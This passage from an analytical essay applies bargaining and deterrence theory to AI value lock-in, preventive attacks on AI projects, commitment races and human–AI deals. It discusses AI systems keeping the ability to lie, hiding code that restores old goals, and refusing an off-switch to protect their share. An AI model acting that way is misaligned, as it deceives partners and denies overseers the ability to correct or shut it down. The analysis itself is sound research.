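Governments that expect ruin are therefore the most likely to react badly when a rival locks in its values. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premises behind a Chinese attack on American AI projects. It starts from the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligent AI. That would mean the end of Communist Party rule, or of China's standing as a great power. Leaders who believed this about America's present aims would have little to fear from a change in them and much to hope for. Proof that the aims were permanent would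 be very bad news for those leaders, even if Washington meant it to reassure them.

### The value of waiting

So far B has had only one opportunity to attack. If it can also attack later, it has another reason to hold back now, because waiting lets it see what happens first. This reason doesn't depend on B being optimistic about A.

Economists have studied this reason closely. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when someone is deciding whether to develop a natural area, and will later know more about its value, losing the chance to reconsider counts against developing it now. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by investing, so it may be right to wait even if the project looks profitable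 today. Neither work is about preventive war, but going to war is about as irreversible as any decision a government makes, and the enemy might have become less hostile without it.

Suppose B would lose 20 units by attacking A now, or 30 by attacking later. A's aims are equally likely to do B no harm or 100 units of harm, and B will find out which before its later chance to attack. If B waits, half the time it loses nothing and half the time it attacks and loses 30. It therefore loses 15 on average by waiting, less than the 20 it would lose by attacking now.

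If B has no later opportunity to attack, it loses 50 on average by waiting and should attack at once. The chance that A will be harmful is one-half in both cases, but a second opportunity raises the highest chance of harm B can tolerate from 20 percent to two-thirds.

Waiting is better for B only if B is fairly sure of that second opportunity. If s is the chance that B will still be able to attack after learning A's aims, its expected loss from waiting is 15s + 50(1 − s). This is less than the 20 it would lose by attacking now only if s is above about 86 percent. B also does better to attack now if its loss from a later attack would be more than 40, twice the loss from attacking now.

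AI may put both conditions in doubt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to derail any attempt. They would use covert sabotage and cyberattacks first, and missiles only as a last resort. The paper notes that stronger security and AI-driven surveillance might make sabotage infeasible, leaving only missiles. A state that expects this has less drastic options now than it will have later.

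There may also be no later opportunity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that can retaliate survives by waiting, and striking first becomes less attractive the more destructive a nuclear war would be. It assumes that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the other side in every domain, so retaliation is impossible and waiting offers no protection. The paper models deploying AGI before a rival does, not bombing the rival's laboratories, but the assumption would matter just as much for an attack. If it is right, B is in the position where it loses 50 by waiting.

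*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces much of the danger to the expectation that the first state to build AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. Resilience should deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed, but timing matters. In the example above, if A's defences raise the cost of attacking from 20 to 45 overnight, B may have missed its chance. But if B can see A building them over several years, it has a reason to attack before they are ready.

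If B knows that A's aims are harmful and A locks them, B does best to attack now. It loses 20 if it attacks now, 30 if it attacks later and 100 if it never attacks. Before the lock, waiting had a smaller expected loss than attacking now because there was an even chance that A would become harmless. If A had locked harmless aims instead, B would have no reason to attack now or later.

The effect of a lock depends on what B was waiting to learn. Suppose A's values can't change, but B doesn't yet know what they are and will find out in time to act. B's average loss from waiting is still 15, and B still waits. Although B can no longer hope that A will change, it can still hope that A is better than it looks. A lock therefore does the most damage to a government that has already convinced everyone it is hostile.

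### How an announced lock sets a deadline

A lock may take years to build, and the rival, B, may hear about it in advance. B can then wait to see whether A improves, but it must decide before the lock takes effect.

Suppose A's aims are harmful and B knows it. A will gain its advantage in ten years, and there is an even chance that its aims will have become harmless by then. B's loss from attacking rises steadily from 20 today to 25 after five years and 30 after ten. Without a lock, B waits the full ten years and attacks only if A's aims are still harmful. B's loss is then 15 on average, and the chance of war is 50 percent.

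Now suppose that A announces a lock that will take effect in five years, and that A has a one-in-four chance of changing before then. B waits until just before the lock and attacks if A is still harmful. B's expected loss is 0.75 × 25, or 18.75, which is still less than it would lose by attacking today. But the chance of war rises from 50 to 75 percent. If the lock will take effect next month, A has almost no time to change, and war is nearly certain.

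At the five-year mark, A's power and aims are the same with or without a lock. Without a lock, B would still do better to wait another five years, even though A had failed to improve in the first five. If A has announced a lock, B knows that A's aims can't improve after that date, so it has reason to attack then.

Rivals in AI otherwise seem to lack such a date. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay by Michael Mazarr of RAND, objects to MAIM partly on the ground that there is no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. IAPS likewise sees no discrete threshold for superintelligence. In its view, the gap between the two countries' capabilities is what matters, and reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically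 give a country supremacy.

Mazarr expects this vagueness to make each side watch the other with near paranoia, because neither would know when the critical moment had come. But vagueness also lets a cautious government keep putting off the decision. An announced lock would make that harder, because the hawks in B's cabinet could point to a date after which A's aims would never improve.

A might try to avoid this by keeping the project secret until the lock was in place. B would then know of no deadline, but it would still have the suspicion of a hidden lock described above. If B discovered the project late, it would have less time to see whether A improved and more reason to assume the worst about A.

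### Acceptance, agreement or coercion

A state may have strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fear what the rival will do with it. Broadly, it can accept the deployment, try to reach an agreement before then, or use coercion to stop it. A lock changes how attractive each option is.

Accepting a rival's power avoids a conflict, and great powers have sometimes chosen to do it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb, and Britain let the United States overtake it without a war. But acceptance is easier for a state that expects to outlast the rival's present government. If the rival is about to fix its aims, acceptance means living under them permanently. This is tolerable if the aims are tolerable, but otherwise it is the worst of the three options.

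An agreement could require safety tests before deployment and settle which goals the AI would serve. Goals such as medical research and clean energy would probably cause little trouble, but promoting one narrow ideology would alarm almost every other government. Both sides have reason to negotiate hard before A locks the AI's goals, because the talks are their last chance to influence them. Locking might even help preserve the agreement, if A locks the goals they agreed on. But two years is a short time to settle such questions, and a state that doubted the talks would finish in time might prepare an attack during them.

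Coercion ranges from sanctions through sabotage to military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme has faced all three, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked some of its centrifuges. Sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined state but seldom stop it. Before A locks its values, delay gives them more time to change, and B may be able to sabotage the lock itself to keep them changeable. Once A has locked harmful values, delay helps B only if it can use the time to catch up or build defences. Limited coercion is therefore most attractive in the last years before a lock takes effect. After that, B has less to gain from anything short of disabling A.

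*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) draws a similar distinction in a model of a rising and a declining state. "Hassling" a rival and keeping up a trade barrier are both costly, but only hassling slows the rival's rise. The barrier may still discourage war, because it shrinks the resources the two states would fight over.

### How likely is an attack on an AI project?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when states might be tempted to start a preventive war over AGI. They consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats that judgement.

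Clark (2025), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes an analysis in which the risk depends on four variables: the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first mover's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that has fallen behind can hope to catch up.

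A value lock most directly affects the fourth variable, because it can make conflict look less likely if B can tolerate A's aims, and almost inevitable if B cannot. The other three variables determine whether that change is enough to cause an attack. They correspond roughly to V_B and c in the game. If c/V_B is very high or very low, B will do the same thing whether or not A locks its values.

c/V_B may be very low for some kinds of attack. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller counts cyberattacks, assassinations and barely noticeable sabotage among the possible means of preventive attack, alongside missile strikes. Some would take few resources, and an attacker that expected to escape detection would have little fear of retaliation. If c/V_B is 0.05, B will attack in both of the opening examples, with or without a lock. Locks are more likely to determine whether B risks a large,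 open attack that could grow into a general war, because B would need to be much more worried to launch one.

The ratio may be very high for attacks on nuclear powers, and not only because a nuclear war would be so destructive. In the same volume, Fearon argues that AGI would not give its owner a reliable way to destroy another country's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against them. Even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and it could extract only limited concessions by threatening one. If B has nuclear weapons and accepts this argument, it has much less to lose from A's rise than in Patell and Guest's game. B might then have no reason to attack even if A proved that its aims were hostile and permanent.

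Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts, and a government might attack out of fear of a disarming strike that was never technically possible. He also mentions a reason for China to do nothing. It might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put the technology to better use, and attacking those companies would undermine that plan.

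Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive war is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. In the game, the attacker is the state that has fallen behind, but their finding suggests that the more dangerous case is a leader attacking a rival that is about to catch up. If the leader fears what the rival might do with AGI, fixing the rival's values on harmless aims should reassure it, and fixing them on hostile ones gives it a reason to attack while it still has the monopoly. But if the leader simply wants to remain the only state with AGI, the rival cannot protect itself by fixing its values, whatever they are.

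## Can rivals with fixed and conflicting values still make a deal?

In the games so far, B could only attack or accept whatever A did with its advantage. Most real rivals can also try to divide what they are quarrelling over. If A and B can find a division that both prefer to war, and can keep to it, B may have no reason to attack, even if A's hostile aims will never change.

### The range of possible deals

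Fearon models a dispute as being over something two states can share, such as territory, and war as a lottery in which the winner takes all of it but both sides suffer losses from fighting. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 to each side, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A's expected payoff from war is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers peace if it gets more than 0.5, and B prefers peace if it gets more than 0.3, which leaves less than 0.7 for A. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both.

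If A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the combined cost of the war, which is 0.2 here. The range exists even if both sides will always want the whole territory.

How badly the two governments want the territory does matter, because Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of winning. If both wanted it ten times as much and war did the same damage, each side's cost would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The range of deals both prefer to war would then run only from 0.59 to 0.61. Governments with fanatical aims can therefore still make a deal, but they have very little room for error in finding one.

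The result also assumes that neither side likes to gamble when defeat could mean ruin. Fearon thinks this is true of nearly all leaders, with Hitler a possible exception. And it assumes that fighting is costly, which may not be true for every AI system. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) distinguishes conflicts that leave the AI systems themselves worse off from conflicts that are costly only by human standards. Suppose A were a spiteful system that valued the damage a war did to B at 0.3. Its cost of war would be −0.2, so it would refuse any share below 0.8, while B would still refuse to let it have more than 0.7. No division would be acceptable to both, and if A's values were fixed, the deadlock would be permanent.

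### Fixing the division instead of the goals

The commitment problem returns if one side is growing stronger. Suppose the territory yields one unit of revenue a year for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps all the revenue from then on. A war costs each side one unit whenever it happens. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.95 after a year.

If B attacks at once, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1, or 3 units. If it waits, A can give it at most 1 unit in the first year, which is all of that year's revenue. After that, B's chances in a war will be so poor that A can take everything, and A cannot credibly promise not to. B therefore attacks, even though splitting the revenue 60/40 for the whole ten years would have given A 6 units and B 4, compared with 5 and 3 from a war.

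Protecting B's 40 percent would prevent this war, but fixing A's values would not. If A could not reopen the division, B would have no reason to attack, even if A still wanted the whole territory. Securing the division can therefore matter more than fixing anyone's ultimate goals.

A would find it hard to keep to the split, because once it is stronger, it can expect 7.55 units from fighting for the remaining nine years' units and only 5.4 from keeping to the split. Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. In the example, A would have to keep its chance of winning at or below two-thirds. B could then get 1 unit in the first year and at least 2 more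 later by threatening to fight, for a total of at least 3, which is as much as it expects from attacking now. A would keep 7 units, so it would do better by limiting its own rise than by fighting a war now.

Fearon points out that B has a commitment problem too. If B could commit to fighting later rather than giving way, A would have to offer it more. But here A would concede at most 1.45 of the last nine units to avoid a war, so B's total would be 2.45, still less than the 3 it expects from attacking.

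The problem is worse when the thing to be divided is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. But Goldstein cites a later paper in which Fearon argues that rational states may be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts continuously rather than in jumps.

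### When each side objects to what the other does with its share

The arithmetic so far has assumed that each side cares only about its own share. Rivals with conflicting values often care about the other side's share too, because they dislike what the other will do with it. Fearon's model can account for this with one addition that is not in his paper: each side loses k for every unit the other holds.

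If A has a share x, its position is now worth x − k(1 − x). A war gives A everything with probability 0.6, and gives B everything with probability 0.4, in which case A loses k. A's expected value from war is therefore 0.6 − 0.4k − 0.1. A prefers the division if

x > 0.6 − 0.1/(1 + k),

and the same steps for B give

x < 0.6 + 0.1/(1 + k).

The width of the range falls from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + k). When k is 1, each side minds the other's holdings as much as it values its own, and the range runs from 0.55 to 0.65. When k is 9, it runs from 0.59 to 0.61.

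The range of acceptable deals narrows as k grows but never closes. Hatred of B makes victory more attractive to A, but it makes defeat more frightening in the same proportion, since B would then hold everything. On average, war keeps no more territory out of B's hands than a 60–40 split does, and it is more destructive.

This changes if the harm does not depend on the size of the rival's share. A might think that B's treatment of its own people is an atrocity wherever it happens, or fear a weapon that B could build on even a small piece of land. Suppose each side loses h for as long as the other holds anything at all. Both sides then lose h under a settlement, but only the loser does after a decisive war. A will refuse any share below 0.5 + 0.6h, and B will refuse to let A have more than 0.7 − 0.4h. The range of shares both would accept has width 0.2 − h, so no deal is possible once h exceeds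 0.2. Slantchev's university lecture *The Causes of War* (2005) lists "costs of peace", which are close to the harm from a surviving rival, as a cause of war in their own right, alongside hidden information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

When rivals' values conflict, verifiably fixing those values can rule out a deal they could otherwise have made. Suppose A and B each have a practice that harms the other by 0.01 a year, and each expects the other to abandon its practice in about ten years. The total harm to each is then 0.1, and they can still make a deal. If both prove that they will continue for fifty years, the total rises to 0.5, and no division of territory is acceptable to both. They might still reach a deal if B cares less about its practice than A does, because B could agree to stop in return for more territory. But that depends on whether B's fixed values allow it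 to stop and whether A can trust it not to start again.

### Indivisible stakes and mistakes about strength

Some stakes seem to rule out compromise. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon doubts that the stakes themselves often prevent a deal. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, the United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery.

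A and B could likewise draw lots for the throne, with a 60 percent chance for A's candidate, and each would expect 0.1 more than from a war. But if B lost the draw, it could still fight and expect 0.3 instead of nothing. A would therefore need some assurance that B would honour the result, which is again a commitment problem. Fearon thinks leaders usually do not try such schemes because of politics at home; two kings taking turns, for instance, would have violated too many conventions. Fixed values could rule out these schemes just as firmly. If an AI system's goals forbade it to accept a lottery, turn-taking or compensation, every dispute it had would be indivisible.

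Deals also fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.75, it will refuse any share below 0.65. If B puts A's chance at 0.5, it will refuse to let A have more than 0.6. No deal is possible once their estimates differ by more than 0.2, or by more than 0.1 if k is 1. To reach a deal, rivals who detest each other's values therefore have to judge each other's strength more accurately than rivals who only want the same territory.

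Even if A proves its values to B, B may still misjudge the strength of A's army, and A can't easily correct that by talking because it has an incentive to bluff. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Many Russians had a very low opinion of the Japanese army before the war. Japan could not have changed their minds by announcing that its army was strong, because Russia would have had no reason to believe the announcement. Explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

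An AI system might solve this problem by making itself unable to lie. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives a reason it might not want to. In the paper's example, an AI system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who cannot tell which will only raid the fields, which does fairly little harm. But if the system cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true. The attacker can then infer from silence that the castle is weak, and destroy it. Being unable to lie therefore replaces a small, certain loss with an even chance of disaster, so the system may prefer to remain able to lie.

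### A successor that serves both sides

Neither side would have to trust the other to keep a deal if something else enforced it. Finnveden and colleagues propose in *AGI and Lock-in* that rivals jointly build AI systems around a compromise and arm them to defend it. In the ten-year example, A would still become stronger than B but not stronger than these systems, so B could count on its 40 percent.

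*What is a "value handshake"?* describes a related proposal. In a value handshake, two superintelligent AI systems with incompatible goals could predict the outcome of a war and divide the universe according to their military strength or chances of victory. If their goals were compatible enough, they could merge into one system that pursued a weighted average of the two.

A successor that gives weight to both rivals' goals may still serve only one of them. Suppose A wants only paperclips, B wants only thumbtacks, and the two take the same resources to make. They build a successor that values a paperclip at 0.6 and a thumbtack at 0.4. It will make only paperclips, because it always values one more than a thumbtack, so B gets nothing. The designers could avoid this by reserving 40 percent of the resources for thumbtacks, or by making each further paperclip count for less than the one before.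 A merger is better than simply dividing the resources only if some uses of them serve both goals. If one plan gave each side 70 percent of what it could achieve with all the resources, both would do better than with 60 and 40 percent.

Miller and colleagues describe how such a compromise could go wrong later. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goals to give equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their new values, the extra thumbtacks that all three could make together outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximiser has consented to both changes and now works against paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

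It could have protected itself with a clause forbidding any later change that was worse by its original standard. But such clauses can make partners suspicious, because the old goals still influence what the system does next. A partner would also worry about deception, because each side gains most if it only pretends to change. Miller and colleagues suggest that a system might hide code that later restored its old goals, and that other systems, expecting this, would trust a change of goals less. The two sides would therefore need to be able to inspect the successor, and themselves, very thoroughly.

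Even a sincere handshake would lock in the balance of power that existed when the parties made it. Groups with no army or AI system of their own might get no weight. The handshake would also preserve the parties' mistakes, such as a moral error they share or a goal based on confusion. Finnveden and colleagues say that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

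Part of the reply is that a war would also reward strength, and would destroy a good deal. In the ten-year example, B attacks because nothing preserves the present balance, so freezing it would keep the peace. To deal with mistakes, Finnveden and colleagues propose institutions that resist all change except through a few processes their founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The founders could also start with an arrangement they expect to last a few decades, then make it more durable as they become surer of what they want. In the meantime, some stability might be necessary to stop anyone else from locking in something worse.

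This reply addresses the problem of mistakes, but it brings back some of the original danger. If a vote or a change of heart could alter the division, B would again have to worry about what A's voters might decide. The parties could limit that risk by fixing the shares and letting each side change how it uses its own, or by allowing changes to the shares only when both agree. Requiring both to agree would let them correct an error they both recognized, but it would not help a side that had made a bad bargain, because the other could veto any improvement.

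### Using a lock to demand more

Besides protecting a deal that the two sides have already reached, a lock could help one side get a better deal. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI system might change its own goals for this purpose. Normally, a system that wants paperclips has good reason to keep wanting them, because it would make fewer if it wanted something else. But if other agents can see the change and will treat the system better because of it, the change may lead to more paperclips.

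In the simplest case, two agents divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. If one would find it unbearable to get less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both have the same aversion, both get nothing.

In the territorial dispute, A could lock in a preference for war over any share below 0.69. B would then give in, because the remaining 0.31 is slightly better than the 0.30 it expects from a war. B could likewise lock in a refusal to let A have more than 0.51. If neither locks in a demand, we assume they split the difference.

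| Who locks a demand | A's expected value | B's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A only | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| B only | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Both, which means war | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If the two must decide without seeing each other's choice, A gains 0.09 by locking when B does not, and loses only 0.01 by locking when B does. A should therefore lock unless it thinks B is more than 90 percent likely to lock, and the same goes for B. In the game's only symmetrical equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its odds of locking, each locks with a probability of 90 percent and the chance of war is 81 percent. With more modest demands, such as 0.65 for A and 0.45 for B, each would lock half the time and the chance of war would fall to 25 percent.

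If B can see that A has already locked, B gives in and there is no war, so each side has a reason to lock first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this a commitment race and compares it to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. The outcome depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not necessarily on which commits first in time.

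Kokotajlo mainly worries that agents in such a race will commit before they have thought enough. For example, two AI systems that have not yet met might each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Both rules give A 0.6 in the territorial example, but they give different divisions in less symmetrical disputes. When the systems meet many years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, so they fight.

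An agent has a reason to resolve to resist threats, since nobody gains by threatening an agent that will never give in. But Miller and colleagues also have trouble saying what counts as blackmail. The agent who insists on $80 seems close to blackmail, while a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays is not, and it is hard to write a rule that always separates the two.

One objection is that agents clever enough to make such commitments would foresee the disaster. Kokotajlo replies that it would be wiser for them to learn more first, but each does better by committing early, so they may commit while they are still less wise than we are. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could make itself unable to back down simply by altering its code, could prove this more easily than a person can, and might care less about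 its reputation. He is still not certain that the problem is a big one.

The question still seems unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that an AI system could resist another's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other system. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the scheme might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

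The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, proposed a more developed approach in an April 2026 research agenda. Its example is two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either sees the other's commitment. The group looks for *safe Pareto improvements*, an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were, so the agents do not have to agree on what is fair.

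In one version, the two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the territorial example, A would then expect 0.6 from a breakdown rather than 0.5, and B would expect 0.4 rather than 0.3. But both sides may demand more because a breakdown would do them less harm, so each will want proof that the scheme has not raised the other's demands. The scheme also requires the loser to honour the result.

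An agent can give its successor a *surrogate goal*, a new goal that the agent does not share, and make the successor care about it slightly more than about the original goal. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then threaten the new goal. The successor concedes as much as it would have before, but carrying out the threat harms nothing that the original agent cared about.

An agent with completely fixed values cannot adopt a surrogate goal. In the agenda's example, a developer forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a safety measure. If a war had already killed the humans who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could have avoided this by including a narrow exception in the rule.

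A lock meant to extort can look to B just like a lock meant to reassure. If A proves that it will never accept less than 0.69, B may not know whether A has always had that preference or adopted it last week. And if B learns that A is preparing to lock its values, B has a reason to lock in a demand of its own first, even if A only wanted to reassure B.

### People and AI systems

A deal between people and AI systems would face most of these difficulties. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win a war. A system's chances are hard to predict from its scores on multiple-choice tests, nobody has fought such a war, and AI systems may analyse the same data differently from people. Many people may also assume that AI systems will never be more than docile tools, and so put the human chance of victory at 100 percent. If the AI side puts its chance at 40 percent, and each side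 would lose a tenth of the total value at stake by fighting, no division can satisfy both.

The balance of power between people and AI systems may also change faster than it does between states. Goldstein points to scaling laws, which predict steady improvement as developers add data and computing power, to abilities that appear suddenly in larger models, and to AI systems that help improve AI. If the two sides bargained over these changes directly, a deal that let an AI system improve itself would make it stronger, and one in which it accepted an off-switch would make it weaker, so either would alter the terms of the next deal.

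In the ten-year example, let the people be A and the AI system be B, and suppose that a working off-switch would raise the people's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.95. The system expects 3 units from fighting now, but could not be sure of more than 1 after accepting the switch. So it would refuse the switch unless something other than its own strength protected its share.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even limited self-improvement shifts power. The arithmetic does allow a limited compromise, however. If the AI system is the rising side, people could tolerate an increase in its chance of winning from 0.6 to two-thirds, provided it conceded everything in the first year. But each further increase would require another concession, and people would need to know how large the increase had been.

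Goldstein also worries that a war between people and AI systems would have no natural limits. Human enemies can spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but an AI system may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. In Fearon's model, a more destructive war widens the bargaining range, so the lack of limits might help the two sides reach a deal, but it would also make the consequences much worse if they failed to reach one.

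Most of Goldstein's remedies leave both sides' goals as they are. Better measurement of AI capabilities would bring the two sides' estimates of their relative strength closer together, and a cap on the growth of those capabilities would make terms agreed today easier to keep. Property and contract rights would allow AI systems to trade with people, giving both more to lose from a war. People might also give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides had a border to bargain over.

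## What does political history show about hope and unchangeable commitments?

No government has ever been able to prove that its aims would stay the same, so history contains no true value lock. It does include rivals who held back because they expected an enemy to change, and constitutions and treaties that their drafters tried to make permanent. These cases bear on the argument only by analogy. The constitutions and treaties fixed rules, borders and weapons, but not what people wanted.

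### Waiting for a rival to change

If hope restrains attackers, states should be more patient with a rival whose intentions they think can still change. The political scientist David Edelstein argued in a 2002 article, *Managing Uncertainty*, that they are. In his account, leaders who are unsure what a rising power wants seldom assume the worst. They tend to cooperate with it as long as they think its intentions are open to influence, and they turn to confrontation when they conclude that it is hostile and will stay hostile. He also warned that cooperation is risky because it can help a rising power grow before anyone knows how it will use its strength.

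In the earlier model, a preventive attack is most tempting when the rival seems hostile and unchangeable (g = 1 and q = 0). But Edelstein's later work suggests another reason for patience, which has little to do with hope. Takshashila's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a review of his 2017 book, explains that established powers often focus on the short-term gains from cooperation. They worry less about the distant future while the rising power keeps quiet, as Deng Xiaoping advised China to do. Once it becomes assertive, they have to think about the long term and start to compete. A rising power therefore benefits from keeping others unsure of its prospects and intentions, because they then face a "now-or-later dilemma". If its aims are hostile, it would lose this advantage by proving that they are permanent.

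Uncertainty about the future can also give a state reason to attack. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* describes a common argument that declining states can never be sure what a rising state will want later, so preventive war is often unavoidable even between states whose goals are compatible. Locking in tolerable aims would remove this danger. Yoder's model offers a less demanding remedy. If the declining state adopts limited containment, short of war, a rising state has less incentive to send dishonest signals, so its conduct becomes a better guide to its intentions.

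Containment was also the name of the best-known policy to rest on hope. In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, Kennan (1947), an American diplomat writing under the pseudonym X, traced Soviet behaviour to the ideology the country's leaders had inherited and the circumstances of the power they had held for nearly three decades. He thought those circumstances would change. Sooner or later, supreme power would pass to a new leader. That had happened only once before in the Soviet Union, from Lenin to Stalin, and millions of people had died during the twelve years the transfer took.

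Kennan advised meeting Soviet encroachment with firm resistance for as long as necessary. According to American Foreign Relations' *Containment*, he predicted that this would put enormous strain on Soviet society, make Moscow's foreign policy more cautious and lead to the "gradual mellowing or breakup" of the system. The West would win in the long run without a preventive war.

Other Americans wanted to fight while they still had the advantage. According to Gentile, a military historian, the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans strongly believed in never striking first. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said openly in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the government disowned the speech. Within days the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War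 College, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

Advocates of a preventive attack on the Soviet Union had a military case. In June 1950 the United States had nearly three hundred atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only ten months earlier, and could reach America only by flying bombers on one-way missions or smuggling weapons into harbours. With each year the United States waited, its losses from launching an attack were likely to be greater.

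Kennan and the advocates of preventive war all thought the Kremlin was hostile, but they expected different things from waiting. If Soviet domination would have been twice as bad for the United States as a war, and Soviet power was sure to grow, then waiting made sense only if the Kremlin had at least a one-half chance of mellowing. Kennan hoped it would mellow, but he also thought the West could keep the Soviet Union in check, so that even a Kremlin that never mellowed might be unable to dominate anyone. Containment could therefore justify waiting even if the chance of mellowing was much lower than one-half.

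Nor is it clear that hope prevented the war. Holloway, a historian of the nuclear arms race, describes a committee that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up in 1948 to assess how effective an atomic offensive would be. It reported in May 1949 that an attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. NSC 68, an American policy paper from early 1950, took a darker view of Soviet aims than Kennan did and still rejected preventive war. It doubted that an atomic strike would make the Kremlin give in, and said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The Berlin blockade of 1948–49 had also persuaded policymakers that combining restraint with resolve could work in a crisis. A government that expected no improvement in Moscow could have rejected preventive war for any of these reasons.

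Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, observes that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints policymakers who want lessons they can apply. Lessons are even harder to draw when historians must explain why a war never happened. Judging how much hope mattered would require knowing what President Truman would have done if Stalin had somehow proved that Soviet aims would never change.

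Soviet power did eventually mellow and then break up, and a change of leader was a major cause. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the Soviet Union collapsed because Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of a system he thought terrible in many ways and was not willing to hold it together by violence. Shulman suggests that AI could make such a career impossible. A ruling party might use an AI system to raise officials' scores on a loyalty index. Those who really believed the party line would score highest, and the next leaders would come from among them. The party could still change its line, so its doctrine would not be fixed. But a rival that saw such a system at work would have good reason to lower its estimate of q, since a reformer would find it much harder to rise unnoticed.

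### Why election losers accept defeat

Hope may also help keep the peace within countries. Przeworski, a political scientist, defines democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". The losers may have millions of supporters, some of them armed, so it is puzzling that they usually accept the result.

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The winner takes more than half of what there is to distribute, the loser gets the rest, and they toss again at the end of the term. The loser would do better in the short run by rebelling, but it gains more by waiting for the next toss if it has a good enough chance of winning later and winning will be worth enough. The winner reasons similarly about whether to hold the next toss. Neither side has to believe that the government represents it or that the procedure deserves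 respect.

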